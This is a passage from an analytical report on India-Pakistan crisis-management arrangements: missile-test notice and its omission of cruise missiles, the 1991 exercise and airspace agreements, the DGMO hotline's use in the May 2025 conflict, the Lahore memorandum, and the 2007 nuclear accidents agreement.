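For years the two countries also avoided testing missiles during crises. Cotton and Pellegrino's *Cruising for a Bruising*, a study of test data up to 2019, found no tests around the Mumbai attacks of 2008 or the air strikes of February 2019. They suggest that both governments had learned from 2002 how easily such signals could get out of control. The 2005 agreement does not forbid tests during a crisis. The Stimson Center's memo avoids crediting the agreement with this restraint, and later events support its caution. On 3 May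 2025, eleven days after the Pahalgam attack and four days before India's first strikes, Pakistan tested the Abdali, a ballistic missile with a range of 450 kilometres.

Pakistan had by then claimed the right to suspend its agreements with India, and it is not publicly known whether it gave notice of the Abdali test. The confidentiality rule makes compliance in 2025 and 2026 hard to measure, because a government that receives a notice has no duty to say so and may prefer not to complain when one does not arrive.

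### Cruise missiles and other gaps

The most important omission is the cruise missile, which flies under power all the way to its target, often at low altitude along a programmed route. It is harder to detect than a ballistic missile and can change direction, so observers are less likely to work out where it is going. India had been testing the BrahMos since 2001. Pakistan first tested its Babur cruise missile on 11 August 2005 (Belal, 2015, *Cruise Missiles and Military Doctrines in South Asia*), five days after the experts had settled the text of the agreement. The omission looks convenient for both countries, since each had a cruise missile programme to keep out of the notice system.

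Cruise missiles have become a large part of both arsenals. Cotton and Pellegrino calculated in 2019 that cruise missiles made up about 19% of India's missile flight tests since 2001 and about 30% of Pakistan's since 2005. In 2009, 2011, 2016 and 2018, the only longer-range missiles Pakistan tested were cruise missiles, so the agreement did not require it to notify India of any longer-range test in those years.

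The location of ballistic missile tests also helps to prevent alarm. Cotton and Pellegrino found that India conducted almost all its tests on its east coast, on the far side of the country from Pakistan, and fired into the Bay of Bengal. Pakistan fired mostly out to sea, and it appeared to aim missiles launched from its one northern site away from India. Cotton and Pellegrino found no equivalent norms for cruise missiles.

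The fighting of May 2025 made the omission more serious. India used cruise missiles and loitering munitions from the start of its campaign, according to War on the Rocks. The Cipher Brief's *Here's Why the Next Clash Between India and Pakistan* reports that India fired cruise missiles at eleven Pakistani air bases on the night of 9–10 May. A Pakistani officer who detects an Indian cruise missile can no longer reason that India has never attacked with one.

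*Pakistan's growing strategic capabilities* (Rizvi, 2026) reports that Pakistan's Army Rocket Force Command tested the Fatah-IV cruise missile on 6 October 2026. The 2005 agreement did not require Pakistan to notify India of this test. Other tests are hard to classify. In April 2026 Pakistan's navy fired an anti-ship missile from a ship. Pakistan owed India notice if the missile was ballistic, but the military statement in Pakistan Link's *Pakistan Navy Test-Fires Indigenous Anti-Ship Missile in Show of Sea Deterrence* (2026) praised its "advanced maneuverability" without saying whether it was. The agreement also excludes air-launched and air-defence missiles. Dawn reported that India tested two air-defence missiles around the time of the signing.

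### Proposals to expand missile notice

In a 2017 essay for the Stimson Center, nuclear policy researcher Frank O'Donnell proposed an expanded notice system, arguing that leaving out cruise missiles left "the dangers of misinterpretation of cruise missile launches and deployments unaddressed". Saalman and Topychkanov (2021), in *Reinvigorating South Asian Nuclear Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures*, summarise his proposal as notice before both ballistic and cruise missile tests, and more contact between the two armed forces because flight times are short. Cotton and Pellegrino also recommend extending notice to cruise missiles. Russian experts whom Saalman and Topychkanov consulted would add launches of space rockets, which resemble long-range missiles in the first minutes of flight.

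India objects mainly to what such an agreement would imply. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) explains that Pakistan has nuclear-capable cruise missiles, while India presents its own as conventional. Indian officials could fear that putting the BrahMos under the same rules as ballistic missiles would undermine that distinction. The accidental BrahMos launch of 2022 did not change India's position. A new agreement would have looked like a concession to Pakistani criticism when India wanted minimal dealings with Pakistan.

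The objection about nuclear status seems possible to meet. The form for the 2005 agreement does not cover warheads, so a similar form for cruise missiles would not require India to admit anything about their nuclear status. The two governments could also sign a separate agreement and describe it as a conventional measure, like their agreement on exercises. The political objection is harder to meet, and the May 2025 conflict has given India more reason to keep its cruise missile operations private.

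China complicates any expansion. The 2005 agreement requires India to notify Pakistan when it tests its longest-range missiles, which it builds with China in mind, but does not require China to notify India of anything. Indian experts told Saalman and Topychkanov that without China in nuclear talks there was little chance of long-term progress on a range of CBMs. Chinese experts mostly opposed three-way talks because China would have to take sides and acknowledge both India and Pakistan as nuclear weapon states.

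One Russian expert described the result as a "cascade security dilemma", in which China arms against the United States, India responds to China, and Pakistan responds to India. This is a strong argument against expecting India and Pakistan to agree on limits to the missiles themselves. It is a weaker argument against advance notice of tests, because giving notice does not disadvantage India in its competition with China, and an Indian cruise missile test can alarm Pakistan whatever China does.

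### The 1991 agreement on exercises

The agreement on missile tests had a precedent in the Agreement on Advance Notice on Military Exercises, Manoeuvres and Troop Movements of April 1991, which followed a series of crises over large exercises, including Brasstacks in 1986–87. The two governments must treat an exercise as major if it involves at least a corps (two or more divisions) along the international border, or at least one division along the Line of Control, where the armies are closer and more often in contact. Each government sends the other its schedule of major exercises through diplomatic channels and gives longer notice for larger formations.

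Under the agreement, the main force in an exercise near the border should also not point towards the other country, and the army should not build up supplies close to the border. These rules address what worried Pakistan during Brasstacks. A corps practising an advance parallel to the border, with its fuel and ammunition far to the rear, is poorly placed to invade. Pakistani commanders can check both points for themselves, at least roughly, by watching roads and railways.

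The agreement helps a government that wants to train its army without frightening the other side, but in the mobilisation of 2001–02, India wanted Pakistan to feel threatened.

Under Article 10 of the agreement, the two countries' naval units should stay at least three nautical miles (about 5.6 kilometres) apart. On 15 September 2026 the Indian destroyer INS Kolkata and the Pakistani ship PNS Hunain collided in international waters in the Arabian Sea. India summoned Pakistan's senior diplomat in New Delhi the next day and accused the Pakistani navy of breaking Article 10, according to Gulf News' *Pakistani ship collides with Indian Navy unit; Delhi summons Islamabad's top diplomat* (2026). Pakistan summoned India's diplomat in Islamabad and alleged that the Indian warship had manoeuvred dangerously, according to The New Indian Express' *Pakistan lodges counter-protest after India summons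 its envoy* (2026).

India's spokesman then blamed a "dangerous overtaking maneuver" by the Hunain, according to Prokerala's *Pakistani naval ship's conduct unacceptable and unprofessional* (2026). India also dismissed Pakistan's response as "usual prevarication", as reported in The New Indian Express' *India rejects Pakistan's allegations over naval collision, calls response 'usual prevarication'* (2026). The collision proves that at least one ship broke the three-mile rule, but because the rule binds both ships equally, the collision alone doesn't show which one closed the distance. Still, sixteen months after the two countries had fought, India treated the agreement as binding and demanded that Pakistan's forces respect it.

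### The 1991 agreement on airspace

The two foreign secretaries signed the *Agreement Between India and Pakistan on Prevention of Air Space Violations* in New Delhi on 6 April 1991. The text, held in PA-X, a database of peace agreements, sets limits on military flights by type of aircraft.

| Aircraft or flight | Minimum distance from the other side's airspace |
|---|---|
| Combat aircraft, including reconnaissance planes, jet trainers and armed helicopters | 10 km |
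| Combat aircraft flying from eight named bases near the border, such as Amritsar and Lahore | 5 km |
| Unarmed transport, supply and observation aircraft, including unarmed helicopters | 1 km |
| Aerial surveys, rescues and emergency supply drops | Under 1 km allowed, with details given in advance |

Each side must also give notice of air exercises close to the other's airspace, even if its aircraft will keep to the limits. If an aircraft strays into the other's airspace by mistake, its air force must investigate promptly and tell the other air force's headquarters what it found. The non-attack agreement does not require a similar explanation. For urgent matters of flight safety, officers can use the telephone line between the two army headquarters.

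The worst test of these rules came on 10 August 1999, when Indian fighters shot down an Atlantique, a Pakistani naval patrol plane, and killed all 16 people on board. CAPSS (2026), an Indian air power institute, writes that Indian radar picked up the plane inside Pakistan at 10.51 and that its track first touched the border at 10.54. By this account, the plane broke the 10-kilometre limit at least twice. CAPSS describes the limit as covering all aircraft except helicopters, but the agreement applies it to combat aircraft and lets unarmed transports come as close as a kilometre. The difference matters because a radar operator sees only a moving track and may not know which limit applies. India could cite the agreement afterwards to justify its decision, but the agreement had not prevented the plane's approach or the shootdown.

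The agreement does not mention drones. A large surveillance drone could count as a reconnaissance aircraft, which would keep it 10 kilometres away, but a soldier's small quadcopter is harder to classify, as is a loitering munition, which is both aircraft and weapon. Both countries sent drones across the border in May 2025 as acts of war, so a clause on drones would not have stopped them, but it could help with drones that stray in peacetime.

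Longer-range weapons have also made the 10-kilometre buffer less useful. A fighter can fire a missile at a target far inside the other country without entering the buffer. The buffer still prevents accidental crossings, but it no longer gives much warning of an attack.

### Which events suit advance notice

Advance notice has worked best for events that are discrete, planned and visible to the other side. A ballistic missile test meets all three conditions. It has a clear beginning and end, engineers prepare it well ahead, and the rival can compare the notice with what appears on its radar. The testing government has to warn aircraft and ships anyway, so telling its rival takes little extra effort. The rival also has a fair chance of detecting a test it was not told about, as Pakistan did with India's submarine-launched missile in 2016. Corps-sized exercises meet the same conditions for similar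 reasons.

When an event does not meet one of these conditions, the two governments have generally needed another kind of rule. Accidents call for a duty to report afterwards, because nobody can give three days' notice of them. The Stimson Center's memo suggests that notice of cruise missile tests would have left Pakistan better prepared for the stray BrahMos of 2022, but India launched that missile by accident and would have sent no notice. Daily air patrols are planned, but there are too many to announce one by one. Requiring aircraft to stay a set distance from the border works better, because each side can see whether the other is complying.

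New technology is most likely to weaken notification agreements by making tests harder for the other side to observe. A rival's radar may miss a cruise missile flying low over the sea, so some unannounced tests would go undetected, although both governments like to publicise their successes. A government can plan a change to a weapon's guidance software, including an AI system, to the day, but its rival cannot observe the change.

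## Hotlines and their use in crises

A hotline lets one side ask a question and the other answer it within minutes, whereas lists of facilities and notices of missile tests need no reply. India and Pakistan have several hotlines, at levels from the prime ministers' offices down to local commanders on the Line of Control. Only the one between the two armies' directors general of military operations (DGMOs) has a long public record of regular use.

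### The links and who speaks on them

The DGMO line probably dates from December 1971, the date given by Gurmeet Kanwal, an Indian defence analyst. Singh (2014), a study of India's hotlines, and Business Today's *Inside the India-Pakistan DGMO hotline* (2025) also place it after the 1971 war. Some accounts trace it to the 1965 war, perhaps because they confuse it with informal wartime arrangements, such as an understanding about sparing cities, which CLAWS's *Military Confidence Building Measures between India and Pakistan* (2025) counts among the first military measures of 1965 and 1971. According to Kanwal, weekly calls began after Brasstacks and a 1990 crisis that brought an American envoy, Robert Gates, to the region.

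The Indian and Pakistani directors general of military operations (DGMOs) are due to speak every Tuesday at 10 am, or the next day if either country has a public holiday, according to Open Magazine's *The All-Weather Hotline*. They mostly discuss activity along the Line of Control. India's DGMO, usually a lieutenant general, plans and runs operations and briefs the army chief, so he knows what his own troops are doing. Anil Bhatt, a former Indian DGMO, calls the system "not defined in books, but effective in practice". He contrasts it with India's arrangements with China, whose army has no equivalent officer and whose generals need an interpreter.

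The DGMOs do not decide when to fight or stop. Vinod Bhatia of India and Aamer Riaz of Pakistan met on Christmas Eve 2013, the first such meeting in person in 14 years, because their prime ministers had agreed in New York that they should. The two generals agreed to restore the ceasefire on the Line of Control, but they did not discuss who should own Kashmir, which they had no authority to do.

The civilian lines have a thinner record. Manpreet Sethi's *Resilient Nuclear Crisis Communications* (2024) dates a direct link between the prime ministers to 1989. In June 2004 the governments agreed to add a line between their foreign secretaries to prevent misunderstandings and reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. (Sethi says this line connects the foreign ministers, but other accounts say it connects the foreign secretaries.) The Indian Coast Guard and the Pakistan Maritime Security Agency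 have had their own link since 2005 for practical matters at sea, such as rescues and straying fishermen.

| Link | Who speaks, and with what authority | Regular calls | Condition in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGMO line (1971) | Heads of military operations, on operational matters only | Tuesdays, 10 am | Neither army is known to have cut it |
| Local commanders' lines | Officers along the Line of Control, on incidents in their own sector | None known | No public confirmation |
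| Prime ministers' line (1989) | Heads of government, on anything | None known | No well-documented use since 1999 |
| Foreign secretaries' line (2004) | Senior diplomats, on instructions from their governments | None known | No known use in a crisis |
| Maritime link (2005) | Coast guard and maritime security officers, on incidents at sea | None known | No public confirmation |

Even in peacetime the governments often prefer to complain through embassies. Pakistan accused Indian forces of killing two unarmed civilians at the border on 2 October 2026, and India replied that the people involved had crossed illegally. The next day each government summoned the other's top diplomat, as CNA's *India, Pakistan summon top diplomats over border incident* (2026) reported. Local commanders have hotlines for handling incidents such as illegal crossings. They may also have spoken by phone, but a summons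 is public, which makes it more attractive to a government that wants its citizens to see it protest.

### The DGMO line in May 2025

A weekly call offers no warning of an attack that depends on surprise. India launched its first strikes on the night of 6–7 May 2025, hours after the time set for that week's Tuesday call. Whether or not the generals spoke that morning, the Indian side had worked hard to hide the date. General Chauhan recalls in The Week's *Exclusive Interview/ General Anil Chauhan, chief of defence staff* (2026) that officials changed cars and routes and kept the plan from their own households.

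Immediately after the strikes, India's DGMO, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, tried to explain to his Pakistani counterpart, Major General Kashif Abdullah, why India had felt compelled to hit what it called terrorist bases. Pakistan "brusquely turned down" the approach and told him to expect a severe response, according to Free Press Journal's *Did attempt to communicate in immediate wake of Operation Sindoor*. Ghai said he made the attempt after the strikes, though the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi later accused the government of informing Pakistan beforehand. The timing matters because a warning before the strikes could have led to Indian pilots' deaths, while a message afterwards could at most have persuaded Pakistan that India had finished.

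For the next three days, India told foreign governments that it would talk to Pakistan only through the DGMOs. Both sides escalated during that time. No call came over the DGMO hotline, their main crisis line, according to an unnamed Indian source in a newspaper report carried by the digital newsstand Magzter.

Chauhan says Pakistan was still promising 48 hours of attacks at about 1 am Pakistan time on 10 May, but by 9.15 am the Pakistanis "had picked up the phone". Brut reported that he put the contact at about 10 am in a lecture in August 2026. The two times nearly agree if 9.15 was also Pakistan time. Ghai says in NDTV's *'Received A Message From Pak'* that he was reviewing the night's events with his staff when he received a hotline message asking whether he was willing to talk.

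India continued its attacks. The air chief asked Chauhan whether he should still strike the air base at Sargodha, and Chauhan told him to go ahead and find two more targets. The air force chose Skardu, in the northern mountains, but attacked Bholari instead because of bad weather at Skardu. These operations lasted until about 12.30 pm. Indian planners had decided beforehand that India must deliver the last strike, and in Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026) Chauhan presents the delay as deliberate. The delay was also risky, because a Pakistani commander who saw more missiles arrive after his side had asked to talk could have concluded that asking was pointless.

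The two generals began their call at 3.35 pm Indian time and agreed on the time and wording of a halt. Firing was to stop at 5 pm, which left them less than an hour and a half to get the order to their forces. That evening, an Indian naval officer confirmed that the halt covered "all military activities at sea, on the air and on the land", according to the Consulate General of India, Hong Kong's *Transcript of Special briefing by MOD on OPERATION SINDOOR* (2025).

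Within hours each side accused the other of breaking the truce (The Fiji Times' *Indian military warns Pakistan against ceasefire violations* (2025)). On 11 May Ghai used the hotline to list Pakistani violations and threaten to answer any repetition "fiercely and punitively" (The Week's *Hotline message sent to Pak DGMO highlighting violation of May 10 understanding* (2025)). Open Magazine reports that the violations then stopped. The threat may have helped, but the violations may also have stopped because a truce along a long front often takes a night to come into full effect.

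The Indian and Pakistani directors general of military operations (DGMOs) had planned to speak again at noon on 12 May, but they spoke at 5 pm because Pakistan first wanted to add other subjects, including the suspended Indus Waters Treaty. The Week's *‘Short, impolite’ chat* (2025) reports that an Indian official replied that DGMOs may discuss "only" operational details, and its source called the conversation "very impolite". The DGMOs still agreed that neither side would fire a single shot, as Hindustan Times reported, and that both would consider reducing troops near the border. A few hours later the Indian army fired at what it took to be drones near Samba and Jalandhar, but the truce survived. Pakistan's foreign minister had already said another round of talks would follow within 48 hours (Dawn's *Pak-India DGMOs discuss ceasefire in 1st round of talks* (2025)).

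Nearly all the detail in this chronology comes from Indian officers, who had an interest in showing that Pakistan asked first. The line may also have worked less smoothly than they suggest. In Global Southasia's *Southasia remains the world’s likeliest nuclear flashpoint* (2026), the Indian journalist Sushant Singh mentions reported disruptions to it "at critical moments". He does not explain whether the equipment failed or someone declined to answer. The remedies differ, because backup equipment would not help if a government had told its general not to answer.

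### How much the Americans mattered

The Indian government denies that anyone mediated. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told members of parliament in May 2025 that India had halted operations only after the DGMOs talked, at Pakistan's request (The Week, *Op Sindoor halted only after DGMO talks at Pak's request*, 2025). Narendra Modi repeated this to Donald Trump by phone on 17 June and added that India "does not and will never accept mediation" (Consulate General of India, San Francisco, *English Translation of Foreign Secretary's statement on the telephone conversation*, 2025). In July, a day after Trump again took credit for ending the hostilities, Jaishankar told the upper house that Modi and Trump had not spoken by phone while they were under way (Laskar, *EAM*, 2025).

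American officials described a broader agreement. Trump announced the ceasefire himself, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that India and Pakistan would start talks "on a broad set of issues at a neutral site". But India's information ministry said the same day that there was no decision to hold talks on any other issue or in any other place, Dawn reported.

India's account is consistent with a larger American role than India admits. According to the foreign secretary's statement, Vice President JD Vance phoned Modi on the night of 9 May to say that Pakistan might launch a major attack, and Modi answered that India would respond even more strongly. The warning came at the most dangerous point of the conflict, when the two countries' DGMOs were not talking to each other.

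Chauhan told The Week that the American role lay "in a different domain altogether" and that any outside contact must have been with the Pakistani side. Three months later he hinted that Pakistan had passed details of the ceasefire to the Americans, according to Hindustan Times' *‘It didn’t leak from us’* (2026). That would explain how Trump came to announce it. But if Pakistani officials were briefing the Americans about the call, the Americans were close to the negotiation, at least on one side. In The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff’s porous account of Operation Sindoor*, Sushant Singh criticises Chauhan for dismissing the effect of third-party mediation.

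The two versions largely describe different parts of the same event. Only the DGMOs could set a time for the ceasefire and order their forces to observe it. American diplomacy may well have influenced Pakistan's decision to call and India's decision to answer, though no public evidence shows how much. The damage to Pakistan's air bases also gave its commanders a reason to stop. Still, it would be unwise to treat 10 May as proof that the two countries can end a war over their hotline without outside help.

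### Unused lines and disbelieved messages

During the 1999 Kargil conflict, India deliberately kept using the DGMO line, with the knowledge of a cabinet committee. General V. P. Malik, then army chief, writes in his memoir that the Pakistani DGMO at first feigned ignorance of the troops who had crossed the Line of Control, but spoke of "defusing the situation" after India began using air power. Malik did not believe the early denials but found the calls useful as a guide to Pakistani thinking. India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, also used the prime ministers' line more than once to reach Nawaz Sharif, but the fighting continued.

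The hotline between the two countries' directors general of military operations (DGMOs) became much more useful once Pakistan's government had decided to withdraw, because the generals then needed to coordinate the movement of opposing troops. They met at Attari, on the Indian side of the border. India's DGMO showed his Pakistani counterpart captured Pakistani maps and identity papers. The Pakistani general cursed the "fool" who had marked the army's internal boundaries on a map, and the Indians gave him the folder. The two officers later exchanged information about prisoners and the dead.

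After gunmen attacked an Indian army base at Uri in September 2016, India requested a hotline call. Pakistan's director general of military operations (DGMO) rejected Indian accusations and asked for "actionable intelligence", according to Aaj English TV's *Pakistan and Indian army DGMO's establish hotline contact*. India later sent soldiers across the Line of Control. The hotline worked, but the officers disagreed about the most important fact, whether the accusations were true, and neither could prove his case by telephone.

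The prime ministers' line played no part in the crisis of February 2019. According to Sethi, Imran Khan wanted to speak to Modi and sent word through diplomats. Neither side is known to have used the foreign secretaries' line over the stray BrahMos missile in 2022, although the line was meant for accidents of that kind.

Messages outside the official lines have also caused trouble. During the crisis that followed the 2008 Mumbai attacks, a hoaxer telephoned Pakistan's leadership posing as India's prime minister, according to Sethi, or its foreign minister, according to other accounts. Sethi cites the episode to show the danger of having no predictable procedure for such calls. If leaders had spoken only over a dedicated line, with a set routine for confirming who was calling, the hoax would probably have failed quickly.

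The record is better for accidents that neither government wanted to exploit, when both sides wanted the same result and only had to arrange it. The DGMOs used their line in October 2011 after an Indian army helicopter strayed into Pakistani territory in bad weather. After the 2005 earthquake, local commanders coordinated relief through five crossing points on the Line of Control. In 2014, local commanders arranged the return of an Indian border officer whom a river had swept into Pakistan.

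### Why the same line gives different results

The DGMOs have agreed several times to stop firing across the Line of Control, with very different results. Sethi lists understandings in 2003, 2013, 2018 and 2021. In 2018 Chauhan, then India's DGMO, and his Pakistani counterpart promised to honour the 2003 ceasefire "in letter and spirit" (Scroll.in's *Indian and Pakistani armies agree to implement 2003 ceasefire*), but the promise soon failed. In February 2021 their successors promised "strict observance" of all agreements from midnight on the 24th, and firing stayed low until the spring of 2025. The officers had the same rank, equipment and powers both times, so the difference in results must be due mostly to the governments and armies behind them.

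Sethi's distinction between technical, procedural and political resilience fits this history. Engineers can make a line technically resilient by encrypting it, protecting it against an electromagnetic pulse and adding a second route. Officers can rehearse the procedures for who answers and what happens next. Political resilience is harder because it requires governments to remain willing to talk when relations are at their worst. Sethi notes that India and Pakistan have repeatedly cut themselves off from working lines.

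Limiting the DGMOs to operational matters makes it easier for them to talk during a crisis. The 12 May call might never have taken place if the generals had first had to settle the Indus dispute, which they should not have the power to settle. However, a DGMO can stop the shooting but cannot remove the reason for it. India wants Pakistan to act against militant groups, and Pakistan wants talks on Kashmir and water, but a DGMO has no authority to deliver either.

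A hotline message also has to be believed, and a state that plans to attack can send reassurances as easily as one that does not. The ceasefire call of 10 May avoided this problem because each side could check whether the other kept its promise. Radar operators would know at once if missiles were still arriving after 5 pm. Pakistan had no comparable way to check a statement about intentions, such as Ghai's message after the first strikes, and it had reason to doubt that message because India had just bombed its territory.

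Even a sincere request to talk can mislead. In *The political resolve was to do something big*, Chauhan suggested to Deshpande that Pakistan may have called because it was losing aircraft and airfields. Two months later he said that Pakistan sought a ceasefire because it believed its own strikes had succeeded. A weakened enemy might send the same message as a satisfied one, for the opposite reason, and the Indian commanders who had to respond within hours could not have been sure which they faced.

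Indian officials have since made calling first politically riskier. They have told audiences repeatedly that Pakistan asked for the ceasefire, and Chauhan says the Pakistanis "folded". In India, Gandhi's accusation made Ghai's attempted contact a political liability too. In the next crisis, each DGMO will know that any call he makes may hurt his government politically at home, which gives him a reason to wait for the other side to call.

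### The Colombo talks and proposals for new links

The Colombo meeting of June 2026 was a Track 1.5 dialogue, meaning unofficial talks that include some serving officials alongside retired officials and experts. Several unofficial rounds had followed the 2025 conflict, but Yousaf reports that it was unusual for serving officials to join. Foreign ministry officials from both countries attended, and participants also included a senior figure from Modi's party, a senior politician from Pakistan's ruling alliance, a former Indian army chief and a retired Pakistani general with experience of back-channel contacts. *What's Driving India-Pakistan's Track-II Talks After Operation Sindoor* (Singh, 2026) uses the label Track II, which normally implies that no serving officials attended.

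According to Sri Lankan media, the meeting's main aim was to improve communication during crises and find ways to prevent or manage escalation. The delegates also discussed terrorism, water and how to pass their ideas to formal negotiators. The meeting produced no known agreement, and Pakistan's Foreign Office declined to comment. A retired diplomat who attended earlier rounds told Yousaf that some Indian participants favoured dialogue but that Modi's government was not ready for it. Still, the guest list is encouraging because politicians from both ruling camps could take a proposal to people able to accept it.

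Specialists have proposed several new links over the years, including one between the two national security advisers. India's adviser works directly for the prime minister and can discuss terrorism or nuclear signals, which a DGMO cannot. But such a channel would depend on two individuals and their standing with their leaders. It would also need regular calls in quiet periods, or it would probably fall into disuse, as the foreign secretaries' line did.

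A pair of nuclear risk reduction centres would rely less on personalities. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up such centres, where duty staff in each capital would exchange missile notices and other messages in agreed formats. India and Pakistan could route their existing missile notices through similar offices, which would give the staff regular work and keep the link in use. A centre could also promptly report an accidental launch. But its staff would still need permission to send anything sensitive, and a government embarrassed by an accident might refuse.

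The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, promotes CATALINK, a secure multilateral network that nuclear-armed states would share and that would be designed to keep working in a crisis. CATALINK could help if a bilateral line failed or a third country became involved, but Indian officials who reject mediation might distrust a network that includes other governments, even if it only carried messages. Sethi's study appeared in a series connected with the project.

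Aizaz Ahmad Chaudhry, a former Pakistani foreign secretary, argues in *How do Pakistan and India go from conflict to dialogue?* (2026) that the two countries urgently need ways to defuse tension during crises. The cheapest step would require no new equipment. The governments could instruct their DGMOs to take any call within a fixed time, even during fighting, and agree that taking it concedes nothing. On 7 May 2025, such a rule would have obliged Abdullah to hear Ghai out, even if he didn't believe him, and the next conversation might have taken place before the fourth day of the war.

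## The Lahore memorandum and the duty to report nuclear accidents

The notices of missile tests and the hotline between the foreign secretaries both go back to a memorandum between India and Pakistan. Their foreign secretaries, K. Raghunath and Shamshad Ahmad, signed it at Lahore on 21 February 1999 in front of their prime ministers. NTI's *Lahore Declaration* (1999) reproduces the text, which lists eight commitments in little more than a page and leaves the technical details to experts, who were to meet "before mid 1999" and work towards formal agreements.

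### The eight commitments

| | Commitment of February 1999 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consult on security concepts and nuclear doctrines, with a view to new CBMs | Expert talks between 2004 and 2012; no agreement on doctrine |
| 2 | Give notice of ballistic missile tests and conclude an agreement on it | Binding agreement, 2005 |
| 3 | Guard against accidental or unauthorised nuclear use, and report dangerous incidents at once | Binding agreement, 2007, in narrower words |
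| 4 | Keep to each side's own moratorium on nuclear tests | Still a declaration; neither has tested since May 1998 |
| 5 | Conclude an agreement on incidents at sea | Never concluded |
| 6 | Review existing CBMs periodically and, where necessary, set up bodies to monitor them | No standing body |
| 7 | Review and improve communication links | Partly done; foreign secretaries' hotline announced in 2004 |
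| 8 | Consult on disarmament questions under negotiation in multilateral forums | Still a declaration; no agreement followed |

Explicitly promising a treaty made surprisingly little difference to whether one followed. The memorandum states that the two sides "shall conclude" agreements on missile tests and on incidents at sea, but only the missile-test agreement exists. The clause on accidents led to a treaty even though it did not mention one.

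The test moratorium has the weakest wording of the eight measures but one of the best records of compliance. Either government may resume testing if it decides that "extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests", wording similar to the withdrawal clauses of major arms control treaties. Neither country has signed the global test ban of 1996, so either could test underground without breaking a treaty. They reaffirmed the moratorium in 2004 and have kept to it for 28 years. The promise is probably only part of the reason, since a test would bring sanctions, and an Indian test would also endanger the civil nuclear trade that other countries opened to India in 2008 on the understanding that it would not test again.

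The lack of an agreement on incidents at sea mattered in September 2026, when Indian and Pakistani warships collided. In *India-Pakistan Navy Ship Collision Sparks Alarm over Unintended Escalation* (Hussain, 2026), Ahmad Saeed, a retired Pakistani vice admiral, said that the 1991 rule keeping such ships three nautical miles apart gives no guidance on manoeuvring and no procedure for investigating an incident, and that the two navies have no hotline. India said the collision "did not cause any major damage", according to The Straits Times' *India, Pakistan trade blame and protests over navy collision* (2026). Neither government released video or tracking data in the days afterwards. The two governments blamed each other, as they had in June 2011, when the Pakistani frigate Babur brushed against the Indian frigate Godavari in the Gulf of Aden.

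In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement of the kind Saeed wants. It set rules for ships that shadow each other, and the two navies met every year to review incidents. In an essay for the Stimson Center, Nathan Cohn argued that India and Pakistan need something similar because both plan to put nuclear weapons to sea, where a collision could involve a submarine that carries them. More rules might not have kept the ships apart in 2026, since at least one captain ignored the rule he already had. The yearly meeting would help more, because officers could compare tracks there without the publicity of summoning an ambassador.

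The promises to review CBMs and improve communications had mixed results. The 2005 missile agreement requires yearly consultations, but the governments set up no body to review all the measures together. The memorandum also called for "fail-safe and secure" communications, but in 2024 the Stimson Center's memo still recommended encrypting the existing hotlines. The first commitment, on doctrine, only required the governments to talk, which they did for some years. They still disagree about the main question. India has promised, with exceptions, not to use nuclear weapons first, and Pakistan refuses to do the same.

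### Kargil and the revival of 2004

The programme moved quickly for a few weeks. On 19 March 1999 the foreign ministers, Sartaj Aziz and Jaswant Singh, met at Nuwara Eliya in Sri Lanka. They agreed that experts would meet within two months to carry out the memorandum and that a wider round of talks would open in May and last six weeks, according to the joint statement published by the Indian Embassy in Washington (1999). They also planned expert visits to discuss the Y2K computer problem.

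By most accounts, Pakistani troops were already moving onto the heights above Kargil while the ministers made these plans. India discovered the troops in May, just as the experts were due to finish their first meetings, and the two armies fought until July.

Historians still dispute how much Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, knew about the Kargil operation when he hosted the Lahore summit. Either he had signed the memorandum in bad faith, or his army had started a war without properly informing him, which made Pakistan's assurances about unauthorised use of nuclear weapons much harder to believe. In October 1999 Pervez Musharraf, the army chief behind the operation, overthrew Sharif. India now had to negotiate with the man it blamed for Kargil, and the military standoff of 2001–02 delayed talks further.

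Talks resumed after Musharraf and India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, met in January 2004. Vajpayee lost an election that spring, but his successor, Manmohan Singh, kept the process going. In less than four years, the two governments agreed on three nuclear measures that followed from the 1999 memorandum: the foreign secretaries' hotline, the missile agreement and the accidents agreement.

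Kargil therefore delayed these parts of the programme until five to eight years after the memorandum, but did not change their basic content. It is a weaker explanation for the parts that were never revived. The governments had several years of fairly good relations after 2004 but did not finish negotiating an agreement on incidents at sea.

### The 2007 accidents agreement

India and Pakistan first discussed a draft agreement in April 2006, during their fourth round of nuclear talks, according to Mail & Guardian's *Pakistan, India reduce risk of ‘accidental’ nuclear war* (2006). Rediff's *India, Pak to sign pact to reduce N-risk* (2007) reported that the security committee of India's cabinet decided in January 2007 to sign. They signed it in New Delhi on 21 February, eight years to the day after the Lahore memorandum. Three nights earlier, bombs on a train bound for the border had killed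 68 people, most of them Pakistanis, but Pakistan's foreign minister still visited.

The official copy, from India's Ministry of External Affairs, has eight short articles and no definitions. Article 2 applies to "any accident relating to nuclear weapons" under a party's jurisdiction or control, if it could create a risk of fallout that harms both countries or of nuclear war between them. A fire in a warhead store near the border could meet the first condition, and the mistaken launch of a nuclear-armed missile would meet the second. A warhead that fell off a trolley deep inside India and did not leak would probably meet neither.

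A further paragraph limits the duty to accidents that may cause a radioactive release across borders "that could be of radiological safety significance or have security implication". The words about security could describe either the release or the accident. If they describe the release, a government has to report only accidents that might send radioactive material over the border. If they describe the accident, a threat to the other side's security is enough to require a report. The second reading is more sensible, because under the first a government would not have to report a nuclear missile that it launched by mistake without a warhead, and the reference to nuclear war would cover little. But a government that wanted to stay silent could rely on the first.

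When the duty applies, the government responsible must notify the other "immediately", a term the agreement does not define in minutes or hours. It must also act at once to minimise the radiological consequences. Article 3 requires each side to act in a way that makes misinterpretation less likely. For example, a government rushing convoys to a burning depot would have good reason to keep its missile units in their barracks.

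Article 4 names the foreign secretaries' and DGMO hotlines as the channels for sending or requesting urgent information. A government that detected an explosion across the border could therefore ask about it, whereas the non-attack agreement has no procedure for questions. Article 5 forbids the recipient to pass the information to a third country without consent, except where the environment, public health or safety is concerned. This restriction should make it a little easier to admit an accident.

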